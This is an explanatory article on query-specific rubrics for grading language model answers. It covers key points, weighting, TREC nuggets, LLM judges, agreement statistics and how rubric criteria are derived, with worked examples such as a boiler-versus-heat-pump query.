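# Query-specific rubrics: grading language model answers by key points and partial credit

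## What a query-specific rubric is

A query-specific rubric is a list of requirements for grading any answer to one particular question. Each requirement, called a key point, is something an answer can contain or lack. A grader, now usually a language model, gives the answer full, partial or no credit for each key point, and a fixed rule turns those decisions into a score. The word "rubric" comes from educational assessment, where it means a scoring guide. Developers of language models use these rubrics to compare models and also, according to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026), to supply the reward signal in training. Some papers call key points nuggets, scoring points, criteria or checks.

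The method exists because many questions have no single correct answer to compare against. A program can mark "Who invented the paper clip?" by looking for a name, but "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, and two of them may share hardly any words. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) examined ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer (one taken as good). Strong answers scored only slightly above trivial ones, too small a margin to tell valid answers from invalid.

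String matching grades answers to open-ended questions worse than answers to factual ones. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from seven language models and checked whether ROUGE-L ranked the answers in the same order. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 100% for identical orderings and near zero for unrelated ones. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlation ranged from −14% to 29%, depending on which model had written the answers. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, it ranged from 44% to 75%. GPT-4, prompted to grade in fine detail, reached 55% to 84% on the open-ended set but had no advantage on the factual one. String matching is therefore a reasonable tool for closed questions, but open-ended questions need a different method.

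### The boiler example and the four steps

The table gives a rubric with five key points, and the verdicts on two imaginary answers, for the query "Should I replace my gas boiler with a heat pump? Compare running costs and recommend one." Explicit points are those the user asked for, while implicit points are those the user did not ask for but a well-informed person would expect.

| Key point | Kind | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
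|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: compares running costs | explicit | 3 | full | partial |
| P2: recommends one | explicit | 3 | full | full |
| P3: gives the upfront cost | implicit | 2 | zero | partial |
| P4: says the result depends on insulation | implicit | 2 | zero | full |
| P5: mentions space or noise of the outdoor unit | implicit | 1 | full | partial |

Answer A might compare a year's gas and electricity bills, recommend the heat pump and warn that the outdoor unit needs clear space. It omits the purchase price and the condition of the house. Answer B might say that a heat pump is "usually cheaper to run" and that installation is "expensive", without giving figures for either, and mention an outdoor unit without saying how large or loud it is. But it explains that poor insulation changes the result, and it makes a recommendation.

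Scoring an answer to a query takes four steps, and the first is to derive the points. A person or model has to decide what a good answer contains, using expertise, documents or a reference answer. The points should also be suitable for checking one by one. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) ask that criteria be stated in natural language, organised by explicit relationships, divided into independent units and open to reproducible checking. P1 and P3 are independent, since an answer can compare annual bills without mentioning the purchase price.

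Criteria also differ in importance. *Rubricon* (2026) labels a criterion critical if it is necessary for an answer to be correct or safe, major if it is necessary for the answer to be complete, and minor if it improves the answer but isn't necessary for correctness. Numbers can replace these labels. The weights in the boiler example follow *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives 3 to critical points, 2 to moderate ones and 1 to minor ones. The paper borrowed this short integer scale from research on school examinations.

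In the third step, a language model acting as judge reads the answer and gives a separate verdict on each key point. Yu and colleagues use 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 otherwise, and have the judge write a short explanation with every verdict. They prefer three fixed levels to a continuous scale because choosing between, say, 0.6 and 0.7 would be arbitrary.

Finally a rule combines the verdicts. In the usual one, which *The Rules of the Game* takes as its basic definition, each key point *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ and the judge gives it a credit *c*ⱼ between 0 and 1:

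score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so questions with five key points and questions with twenty are on the same scale. Other rules are possible, and the choice matters for a pair like A and B, where each answer is better than the other on at least one point.

### Nuggets and content units

The approach is older than language models. In the early 2000s the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, tested question-answering systems on short factual questions, whose answers assessors could mark right or wrong. Answers to definition questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" could not be graded that way. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) reported a pilot with 25 of these questions. For each one, an assessor read all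 the system responses and the question author's own definition, and used them to list "information nuggets", facts that the assessor could judge as either present or absent in a response. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition had to include.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the list had six nuggets. Three were vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One system's response contained the first two and a non-vital nugget, his activism on spinal cord injury, so it scored two thirds on vital nuggets. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the main TREC track adopted the method the same year for its definition questions, which it evaluated separately from factoid and list questions. Non-vital nuggets came to be called "okay". *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) prints the list for AARP, the American seniors'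 organisation, in which its 30 million members are a vital nugget and its heavy spending on research and education is an okay one.

Summarisation researchers arrived at much the same unit by another route. Evaluations at the time scored each summary against a single human-written reference summary, and some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 while some machine summaries scored 0.5. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau assumed that no single best summary exists. They collected several human summaries of the same documents and looked for summary content units, which are pieces of meaning no longer than a clause that recur in different wording. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that express it. In a set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four said that two Libyans had been officially accused, so that unit has weight 4. Three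 dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit has weight 3.

Here, a point's importance depends on how many people chose to include it, whereas a TREC assessor decided importance directly. The Lockerbie units also show that points are treated as independent partly for convenience, since the date of an indictment means little without the indictment. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed this but treated the units as independent so that they could measure how well annotators agreed.

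### Language models as judges

The manual work involved limited use of the method. An assessor writes the nugget list only once, but Lin and Demner-Fushman pointed out that someone must still check every system's responses by hand. Their automatic substitute counted overlapping word sequences, so it shared the weakness of string matching. A language model judge can match by meaning, so it can credit a nugget even when the answer shares no words with it. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe their AutoNuggetizer as a "refactoring" of the 2003 method, with a model both drafting the nuggets and checking answers for them. Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FreshStack*, take about three nuggets per question from Stack Overflow posts and have a model judge whether technical documents, rather than answers, support each one.

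*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the query asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The answer says, among other things, that they received "gold, guns, and other goods" for captives. GPT-4o judged that this answer only partially supported the nugget that rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. A NIST assessor, working from a separately edited list, judged that the same answer fully supported a nearly identical nugget. One such disagreement means little, but when a model makes thousands of these judgments, we need to measure how often and in what way they differ from people's.

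### Measures of agreement

Plain percentage agreement misleads when one verdict is much commoner than the others. Suppose a person and a judge each give 100 verdicts, with only two labels for simplicity:

| | Judge gives credit | Judge gives zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives credit | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person gives zero | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge and the person agreed on 84 of 100 verdicts, but the judge found only 8 of the 20 points that the person marked as missing. Finding missing points is a large part of grading.

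Macro-F1 shows this because it counts the rare label as much as the common one. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that the person confirms, and recall is the share of the person's uses that the judge matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For "zero", precision is 8/12, recall is 8/20 and F1 is 0.50. For "credit", they are 76/88, 76/80 and 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values, 0.70. If the labels are full, partial and zero credit, it averages three F1 values.

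Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible. If both graders kept their overall rates but assigned labels at random, they would agree on "credit" with probability 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704 and on "zero" with probability 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024, for a total of 0.728. The observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.41. A judge that gave credit to everything would agree with the person 80% of the time, but its Macro-F1 would be 0.44 and its kappa would be 0.

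Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of systems or answers. Suppose people rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which uses the squared differences in rank, is 0.80 for the same lists, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Both range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that researchers usually consider a tau above 0.8 good and aim for 0.9.

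A judge can get many verdicts wrong and still have a high rank correlation, because errors can average out over questions. A judge that halved every score would even get a perfect 1, since the order would not change. In the 2024 TREC data, Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 system runs by their average score over 21 queries and found a tau of 0.783 between automatic and mostly manual scores. When they ranked the runs on each query separately, agreement was much weaker, with an average tau of 0.518.

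### Missing content and false content

A grader with a list of key points checks whether an answer leaves any of them out. Other methods split the answer into separate claims and check whether each one is correct. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) does this for biographies. It breaks each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The paper states that this measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. If an answer to the boiler query said only "A heat pump moves heat instead of burning gas", its one claim would be correct, but it would score zero on P1 to P5.

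Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, compute both quantities:

- recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts
- precision = claims in the answer that the evidence supports / all claims in the answer

Grading by coverage alone rewards padding, because the reference facts are fixed before grading while longer answers contain more claims. Voorhees pointed out in 2003 that a system could get perfect recall on every question by returning the entire document collection. Her assessors could not count the claims in a response reliably enough to compute precision, so she penalised length instead. Language models now routinely split text into claims.

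Either measure can be higher than the other. On one set of prompts in the tests by Jafari and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had 33.4% of its claims supported but covered only 7.2% of the reference facts. On another set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote the longest answers, covered 44.4% of the reference facts, but only 28.6% of its claims were supported. Most of the failing claims had no support in the retrieved documents, and far fewer contradicted them, so the low precision figures don't show how many claims were false.

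Some rubrics cover part of the second task. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge record that an answer contradicts a key point, and penalises this more heavily than omitting the point, so that a cautious answer outranks a confidently wrong one. The penalty applies only to errors about the listed key points. An answer to the boiler query could meet all five key points and also say that heat pumps stop working below freezing. This contradicts none of the key points, so a grader would find the error only by checking the answer's claims.

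## Where the key points come from

A judge checks only what is on the list of key points, so a mistake in the list distorts the score of every answer to that query. The points can come from the query alone, from existing rubrics for similar questions, from documents, from one good answer, or from a comparison of better and worse answers. Human experts or language models can write the list from any of these sources.

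### The query alone

The cheapest method is to show a model the query and ask what a good answer must contain. This works for any question, and the model cannot build the list around a particular answer because it sees none. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares lists that models wrote this way with lists by human experts. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers from datasets that already record which answer is better, keeping only pairs that are hard to judge. In many of them, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

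For each query, two annotators independently wrote yes/no requirements without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer merged the two lists and kept only the points the annotators agreed on, usually four to six. The annotators included requirements the user had not stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes for a walking tour for elderly people.

Each model then chose the better answer in every pair, first with no rubric, then with a rubric it had written, and finally with the experts' rubric. The table shows the share of correct choices for four of the seven models.

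| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Some models scored lower because the selection favoured pairs with an attractive but worse answer. This selection probably also makes the advantage of expert rubrics larger than it would be on ordinary pairs, but the advantage was 22 to 28 points for all seven models. Newer models have since replaced these seven, and the gap may be smaller today, although it shrank little from the weakest model tested to the strongest.

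Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the experts' points with those generated by five published methods. Depending on the method, the machine lists contained 26% to 54% of the experts' points, and 54% to 76% of the machine points matched nothing on the expert list. They call these unmatched points hallucinations, which is too harsh, since the experts deliberately left out anything inessential. But the missing expert points are a real fault, and sampling more rubrics did not fix it. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 48.0% of the time with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two points picked at random from the expert list, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

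The most damaging mistakes came from queries that nobody could answer as asked. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it instead of guessing. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and an answer that asked for the rate failed. Another user wanted code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of a different database, MongoDB. The experts required the answer to say that covering all cases is unrealistic, but the model's rubric required particular software libraries and again reversed the correct ranking.

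### Rubrics for similar questions

One remedy for a generic list is to show the model what experts wrote for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. Each criterion carries points, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something harmful. Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote rubrics for 300 conversations. It received either no examples, 20 random physicians' rubrics, or the rubrics of the 20 most similar conversations. In another variant, the researchers trained the model on the physicians' rubrics.

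The table reports resemblance and correlation. For resemblance, a smaller model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close each generated criterion was to its nearest physician criterion, and how close each physician criterion was to its nearest generated one. For correlation, a judge scored physician-written replies twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two sets of scores.

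| How the model wrote the rubric | Resemblance | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| 20 random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| 20 similar examples | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| 20 similar examples, reasoning switched off | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| Trained on physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 |

Similar examples helped only slightly more than random ones. Much of the gain in the best result came from stopping the model from writing out its reasoning first. Even then, the correlation was 0.545, so many replies still get quite different scores under the two rubrics. The trained model's rubrics shared more words with the physicians' rubrics than those written with random examples did, but were less similar in meaning. Retrieval also helped on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions with expert-written rubrics, where similarity to the expert rubrics rose from 0.514 with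 no examples to 0.576.

In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. Given no examples, the model produced ten broad criteria, such as giving "clear, actionable steps" for arranging transport. It missed specific points in the physicians' list, including what to do in particular emergencies while waiting for the transfer.

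It also assigned negative points to good behaviour in five of the ten criteria, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". The judge adds up the points for every criterion a reply meets, so a reply that met all ten would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Such errors may explain why the replies averaged −0.035 under the no-example rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own.

With similar examples, the model wrote more specific criteria for the same conversation but repeated itself. One criterion gives 10 points for advising a transfer and another deducts 10 for failing to stress it, so a single omission makes a 20-point difference. The list gives 7 points for recommending a birth plan, which is of little use to someone already in labour and may have come from a similar question. Across the 300 conversations, the share of physician criteria with no close match fell from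 56% to 41%, while the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from 13% to 17%. The method also needs existing expert rubrics in the same field, so it cannot help with the first questions in a new field.

### Source documents

Documents can supply facts that the wording of the query gives no hint of. At TREC 2024, Pradeep and colleagues used AutoNuggetizer to draw key points from web passages. Participants in that evaluation built systems that search a collection of 113 million passages and write an answer of up to 400 words from what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The 301 queries came from the logs of the Bing search engine. AutoNuggetizer works in four steps:

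1. A language-model tool called UMBRELA grades passages for relevance to the query and keeps those that are at least "related".
2. GPT-4o goes through these passages in turns, starting with an empty list. At each turn it revises the list, which can hold up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words, in order of importance and without repetition.
3. In a separate request, GPT-4o labels each nugget as vital or okay, on the definitions from 2003. The program then keeps the top 20.
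4. GPT-4o reads each system's answer alongside up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support.

For the query about African rulers and the triangular trade, Pradeep and colleagues list 15 nuggets, nine of them vital. Two of the vital ones are that rulers "waged wars to capture more slaves" and that they "captured slaves from raids and wars". These are nearly the same fact, despite the instruction to avoid repetition, so an answer that omits it loses credit twice.

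The choice of documents limits what the list can contain. For the same query, a NIST assessor gave the lowest grade to a passage about merchants who found new trade routes to avoid uncooperative rulers. Nothing from that passage could enter a list based on the assessor's grades, yet one system's answer included this detail. In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) instead extract key points from the pages that people clicked on after typing the query into a search engine. Clicks show what real users wanted to read, but users can click only on pages the search engine offers, and much of a page may be unrelated to their question.

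The boiler query shows what documents add and leave out. Suppose one person writes key points from the query alone, and another extracts facts from an installer's price guide and a page of energy advice.

| Key point | From the query alone | From the documents |
|---|---|---|
| P1: compares running costs | found, in the user's words | found as separate facts about each system |
| P2: recommends one | found, in the user's words | missed |
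| P3: gives the upfront cost | probably found, since the user is considering a purchase | found |
| P4: says the result depends on insulation | easily missed | found |
| P5: mentions space or noise of the outdoor unit | easily missed | found |

The documents contain facts about heating, but P2 is something the user wants the answer to do, so it doesn't correspond to any fact in a price guide. A writer with only the query may well know that insulation matters but could leave it out because nothing in the query points to it. A list made from either source alone would therefore be incomplete, and the two lists would rank Answers A and B differently. Both answers recommend a system, but only B mentions insulation, so B gains credit under the list made from the documents.

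### Human assessors

Pradeep and colleagues judged AutoNuggetizer's lists against lists that NIST assessors wrote or edited. For 20 queries, the assessors read the relevant passages and wrote up to 20 nuggets from scratch, which took about 2.5 hours per query. For each of another 36, they received 30 machine-written nuggets without importance labels and edited the list by adding, removing or merging nuggets, which took about an hour. The assessor who prepared each query's list then read the systems' answers and decided which nuggets each answer contained.

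The assessors' lists were shorter than the machine's, with about 14 nuggets against 18, and a smaller share of those nuggets were vital. The assessors and the machine also labelled some nuggets differently. For the query about African rulers, the machine labelled the rulers' alliances with Europeans as okay, but they were vital in the assessor's edited list.

These differences mattered little for ranking whole systems. For the 45 system runs, Pradeep and colleagues found a Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of 0.887 when assessors edited a draft and 0.727 when they wrote the list themselves. Part of this drop comes from the smaller number of queries, since tau was 0.826 for a subset of 20 edited queries. The rest may come from the drafts, because an assessor who starts with a machine's list is likely to end up with a similar one. Editing therefore saves an hour and a half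 per query but provides a less independent check.

On single queries, the average tau was again much lower, at 0.490 against the edited lists. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o gave the verdicts but used the assessors' nuggets, so much of the disagreement about individual queries came from the lists rather than the verdicts. A developer can use the automatic lists to decide which system is better overall, but Pradeep and colleagues call them inadequate for finding what is wrong with a particular answer.

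Expert lists can also contain conflicting criteria. In the physicians' rubric for the woman in labour, one criterion gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour along, while another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A judge could easily apply both to the same sentence. The double review in *RubricBench* is partly meant to remove such conflicts, but it adds to an already high cost.

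### Reference answers and contrasted answers

Where a good answer already exists, a model can split it into separate facts and use them as key points. The judge then needs little knowledge, because the criterion contains the content to look for. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for producing training questions together with their rubrics, contrasts a criterion requiring the answer to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding with one requiring only "a scientifically accurate explanation" of the same thing, which leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. Four models' verdicts agreed more closely with a fifth model's when they used criteria of the first kind (average Cohen's kappa of 0.72) than when they used the second (0.61), though the second figure is based on only 59 verdicts.

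A reference answer is limited by one author's choice of what to include. The author's mistakes become requirements in the rubric, and other answers lose credit for omitting details the author mentioned only in passing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting answers from four strong models, although models can share errors.

Key points can come from comparing two or more answers to find what separates the better from the worse. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the query, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and asks it for criteria that explain the preference. The model writes "hard rules", which the user stated, and "principles", which are more general qualities. For a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the length limit is a hard rule and original expression is a principle. The same model then compares the two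 answers using the rubric, and *OpenRubrics* discards the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer.

Comparing strong answers with weaker ones focuses a rubric on the points that distinguish them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this by training one model on rubrics drawn from strong models' answers alone, and another on rubrics drawn from comparing those answers with weaker ones from the model being trained. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the first scored 71.1 and the second 76.5. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain for their method. Without their training, an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a rubric and then judged pairs of answers averaged 57.7% across their tests, and the trained version averaged 70.1%. But they trained both the rubric writer and the judge, so this comparison does not show how much the better rubrics contributed.

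Using contrasts risks leakage, in which a detail becomes a requirement just because the sample answers happened to include it. Suppose a rater preferred Answer B on boilers to Answer A, and B also mentioned a government grant. The model might list the grant as a key point, and a good answer for a country without such grants would lose credit. The filter in *OpenRubrics* cannot catch this, because a criterion copied from the preferred answer will also favour that answer in the check.

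Leakage can also carry the labeller's preferences into the rubrics. For scientific and medical questions, Liu and colleagues used two existing reward models (models trained to score answers) to choose the preferred and rejected answers. They acknowledge that the rubrics can then repeat any bias in those reward models.

Comparing answers can miss important content too. Answers A and B both recommend a heating system, so comparing them gives no reason to list P2. Neither gives a purchase price, and B describes installation only as "expensive", so P3 might require no more than that word. Zhang, Feng and colleagues address the first problem by taking the explicit requirements from the query before comparing answers, and by noting content that both answers share. The second problem remains whenever all the sample answers leave out the same thing.

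Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use the model's instructions to try to prevent leakage. The model sees a query with four answers in order of quality and writes three to five criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. Its prompt says to base every criterion on the query, treat the ranking as "guidance, not ground truth", allow for other valid answers, and not reward length for its own sake. These precautions are sensible, but the paper does not test whether the model follows them, as its experiments vary how the criteria are weighted and combined. *RubricBench* takes a stricter approach in which the annotators never see an answer. This rules out this kind of leakage, but the annotators lose the information they could get from comparing answers.

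### Choosing among candidate points

Any of these sources can yield far more points than a grader can use, so the list has to be shortened. AutoNuggetizer asks the model to keep its list in order of importance and cuts it at 20. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how much a list can lose at this stage. Their tasks came from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a client buys a company or signs a contract. In one, the model had to review a supplier's materials, a draft contract and internal emails, and write a memo for a purchasing committee. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. One criterion for the memo was that its summary must give the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

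The method searches the documents in five ways. The first proposes criteria freely, the second goes through the contract clause by clause, the third follows each company or person across documents, and the fourth starts from stated facts. The fifth adds missing figures and references to criteria already on the list. Together they produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each of four test tasks, covering 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more candidates in the same ways added at most 1.5 points.

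The problem was picking a short list from the candidates. The program ranked each candidate by how similar it was in meaning to its five nearest neighbours, on the assumption that recurring points are probably important. The table compares this ranking with a method that repeatedly picks the candidate covering the most remaining criteria on the experts' list. The second method can't be used in practice because it requires the experts' list in advance, but it shows how much of that list a good selection could cover.

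| Candidates kept | Expert criteria covered, by formula | Expert criteria covered, by informed selection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The experiment does not establish whether models can tell which points matter, because a formula ranked the candidates, not a model. The formula places candidates with many near-copies higher, so the top of the list fills up with versions of the same point. Karkehabadi and colleagues also tried two ways of letting a model choose, either by removing candidates one at a time or by keeping one from each group of similar candidates. Both removed useful points and made the list worse overall, by 0.098 on the F1 measure, while filtering with the formula improved it by 0.066. Neither test had a model choose the best 60, so how well one would do is unknown.

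The coverage figure is also uncertain because there were only four test tasks, and the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generated the candidates and judged whether they matched the experts' criteria, with no human check. Coverage was still much higher than in *RubricBench*, where no method found more than 54% of the experts' points. A single request to GPT-5.6 Sol, without the five searches, covered 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than the models in *RubricBench* and was given the source documents, and either could explain the difference.

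### Queries too vague for a rubric

Some requests, such as "explain machine learning", have so many good answers that no list of key points can cover them, and a rubric writer who tries to allow for them all ends up with criteria too vague to check. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore change the query and the rubric together.

Simply asking a model to make the query more specific can produce a rubric that is too narrow to be useful. One user asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". The model rewrote this to ask about the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline, and the rubric then required answers to give the exact figure and attribute it to that guideline. Four sample answers failed all six criteria. A rubric that gives every answer the same score can't be used to compare them and provides no training signal.

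*QUBRIC* avoids this by deciding what the answer should contain before rewriting the question:

1. Four strong models answer the original query, and a model extracts key points from their answers.
2. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario in which they are the only correct core of an answer.
3. A check confirms that the points still answer the new question, that the question does not give them away and that its details are consistent.
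4. A model writes the rubric by contrasting a strong answer with a weaker one.
5. A filter keeps the question only if the model in training satisfies its criteria between 20% and 50% of the time.

The testosterone question became a case in which a sports medicine consultant sees a reading of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter's annual health check. The new rubric includes criteria for ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. Ten of its 13 criteria distinguished between the four sample answers.

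Zhang, Feng and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 such questions. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original, vaguer queries instead lowered the score to 68.6, and training on scenarios written without key points raised it only to 73.6. The model trained on the 8,000 questions became slightly worse at following strict formatting instructions, and its score on a test of this skill fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

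This solution suits training, where developers can choose the questions. It does not help someone grading an answer to a user's actual query, because narrowing the query changes the question. If the user left out something essential, graders can still follow the experts' approach to the savings query and use a rubric that gives credit for identifying the missing information and asking for it.

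## Explicit and implicit requirements

Each key point in the boiler rubric is either explicit, because the user asked for it, or implicit, because a well-informed person would expect it anyway. These definitions follow *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. If a user writes "Compare X and Y and recommend one", the comparison and the recommendation are explicit requirements. If a user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, side effects and costs are implicit requirements.

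A point is implicit if the query requires it without stating it, even if the rubric states it clearly. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as a way of turning implicit intent into explicit criteria. In the boiler rubric, P4 says that the result depends on insulation, but the point is still implicit because the query doesn't state it.

ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. Three experts worked on each task. The first wrote the prompt and criteria, the second reviewed them and sent them back until they were acceptable, and the third made a final independent check. No criteria came from language models, and the work took more than 2,800 hours. The experts had strong STEM backgrounds and knew the general subject area, but were not specialists in the prompt's topic.

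The criteria fall into six categories. The shares come from the conference version of the paper, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| Category | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | unrequested points a well-informed person would expect | 39.4% |
| Explicit requirements | points the user asked for | 27.7% |
| Synthesis of information | connections between sources or parts of the question | 15.8% |
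| Communication quality | clarity, organisation and tone | 7.8% |
| Instruction following | the user's limits on format, tone or content | 5.8% |
| Use of references | suitable citations that support the claims | 3.5% |

### Importance and format

Whether a requirement is explicit is separate from whether it is mandatory. A point is mandatory if an answer is inadequate without it, whether or not the user asked for it, and optional if it only improves the answer. In ResearchRubrics, mandatory criteria have weights of 4 or 5 and optional ones have weights up to 3. Errors have negative weights on the same scale.

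In the boiler rubric, the explicit points have the highest weights. An implicit point could weigh more than an explicit one if, for example, the user had added: "A list of quiet models would be nice too. My carbon monoxide alarm has gone off twice this week."

| | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | recommends one system | lists quiet models |
| Implicit | tells the user to stop using the boiler and get help at once | mentions the space the outdoor unit needs |

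The alarm matters more than anything the user asked about. The missing interest rate in the savings query was a similar but less serious case.

Liu and colleagues treat the two distinctions as one. Their judge applies the "hard rules", which the user stated, before the "principles", which are implicit. This order works for a request with a strict paragraph limit, but it would put the list of quiet models ahead of the alarm. They also describe hard rules as objective, but one hard rule in their example about a vivid character is to use strong imagery and creative language. The user did request this, but nobody can check it by counting.

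Both explicit and implicit requirements can concern content or format. "Keep it under 200 words" is an explicit format requirement. Headings in a long report are an implicit one, because readers expect them but usually don't ask for them. ResearchRubrics puts explicit format requirements under instruction following and implicit ones under communication quality, so its "implicit" category is mostly about content. That category's 39.4% share of the criteria therefore probably understates how many the user never asked for.

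Models seem to be especially poor at finding unstated preferences about style. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well models can interview a user to discover unmentioned requirements about interaction, content and style. The models uncovered a moderate share of the interaction and content requirements, but in almost every setting they found less than 1% of the style requirements. A model that writes a rubric from the query alone may well miss style requirements too.

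### Hard cases

By one test, a point is explicit if an answer can't omit it and still do what the user literally asked.

A query that asks for a comparison of the running costs of a heat pump and a boiler explicitly requires the answer to cover both systems, because an answer that gives the yearly cost of only the heat pump makes no comparison. Using the same basis for both, such as cost per year in the same house, is also an explicit requirement. Servicing is less clear, because some people count it as a running cost and others mean only fuel bills. An answer that compares only the fuel bills still makes a comparison, so by this test servicing is an implicit requirement.

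Some criteria add a threshold chosen by the rubric writer to something the user requested. One prompt in Sharma and colleagues, printed in shortened form, asks whether social media has done more good than harm and tells the system to examine "key domains of society". The rubric gives five points for identifying at least five domains. The prompt explicitly requests several domains, but the printed part doesn't specify how many. A report that covered four domains thoroughly would arguably do what the user asked and still fail a mandatory criterion.

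An unrequested safety warning is always implicit, so the rubric writer must decide whether to include it at all. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user surely does not want to lose current projects or files without a backup, and the deletion may be irreversible, so it is fair to require a check before deleting. A warning about a minor or obvious risk is much harder to justify as a requirement, because it takes up the reader's time without changing anything.

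Warnings can also conflict with a request for a short answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studies rubrics that list criteria such as safety and concision without stating which takes priority. A judge choosing between a safe answer and a concise one must then set its own priority, and it may not say so. GPT-6.1-sol left this priority unstated in 29.8% of cases involving real answers with a verified conflict. The judge may still pick the same winner as a person, so high agreement with human judgments would not reveal the problem. Rubric writers can avoid it by deciding in advance which warnings are worth the extra words.

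The hardest case is a point whose absence only an expert would notice. Heat pumps run more efficiently when they heat water to a lower temperature than boilers do, so some houses need larger radiators. An installer would notice if an answer left this out, but a homeowner who reads the news might not. The definition refers to a "well-informed person", so mentioning the radiators is an implicit requirement only if that person knows about heating systems.

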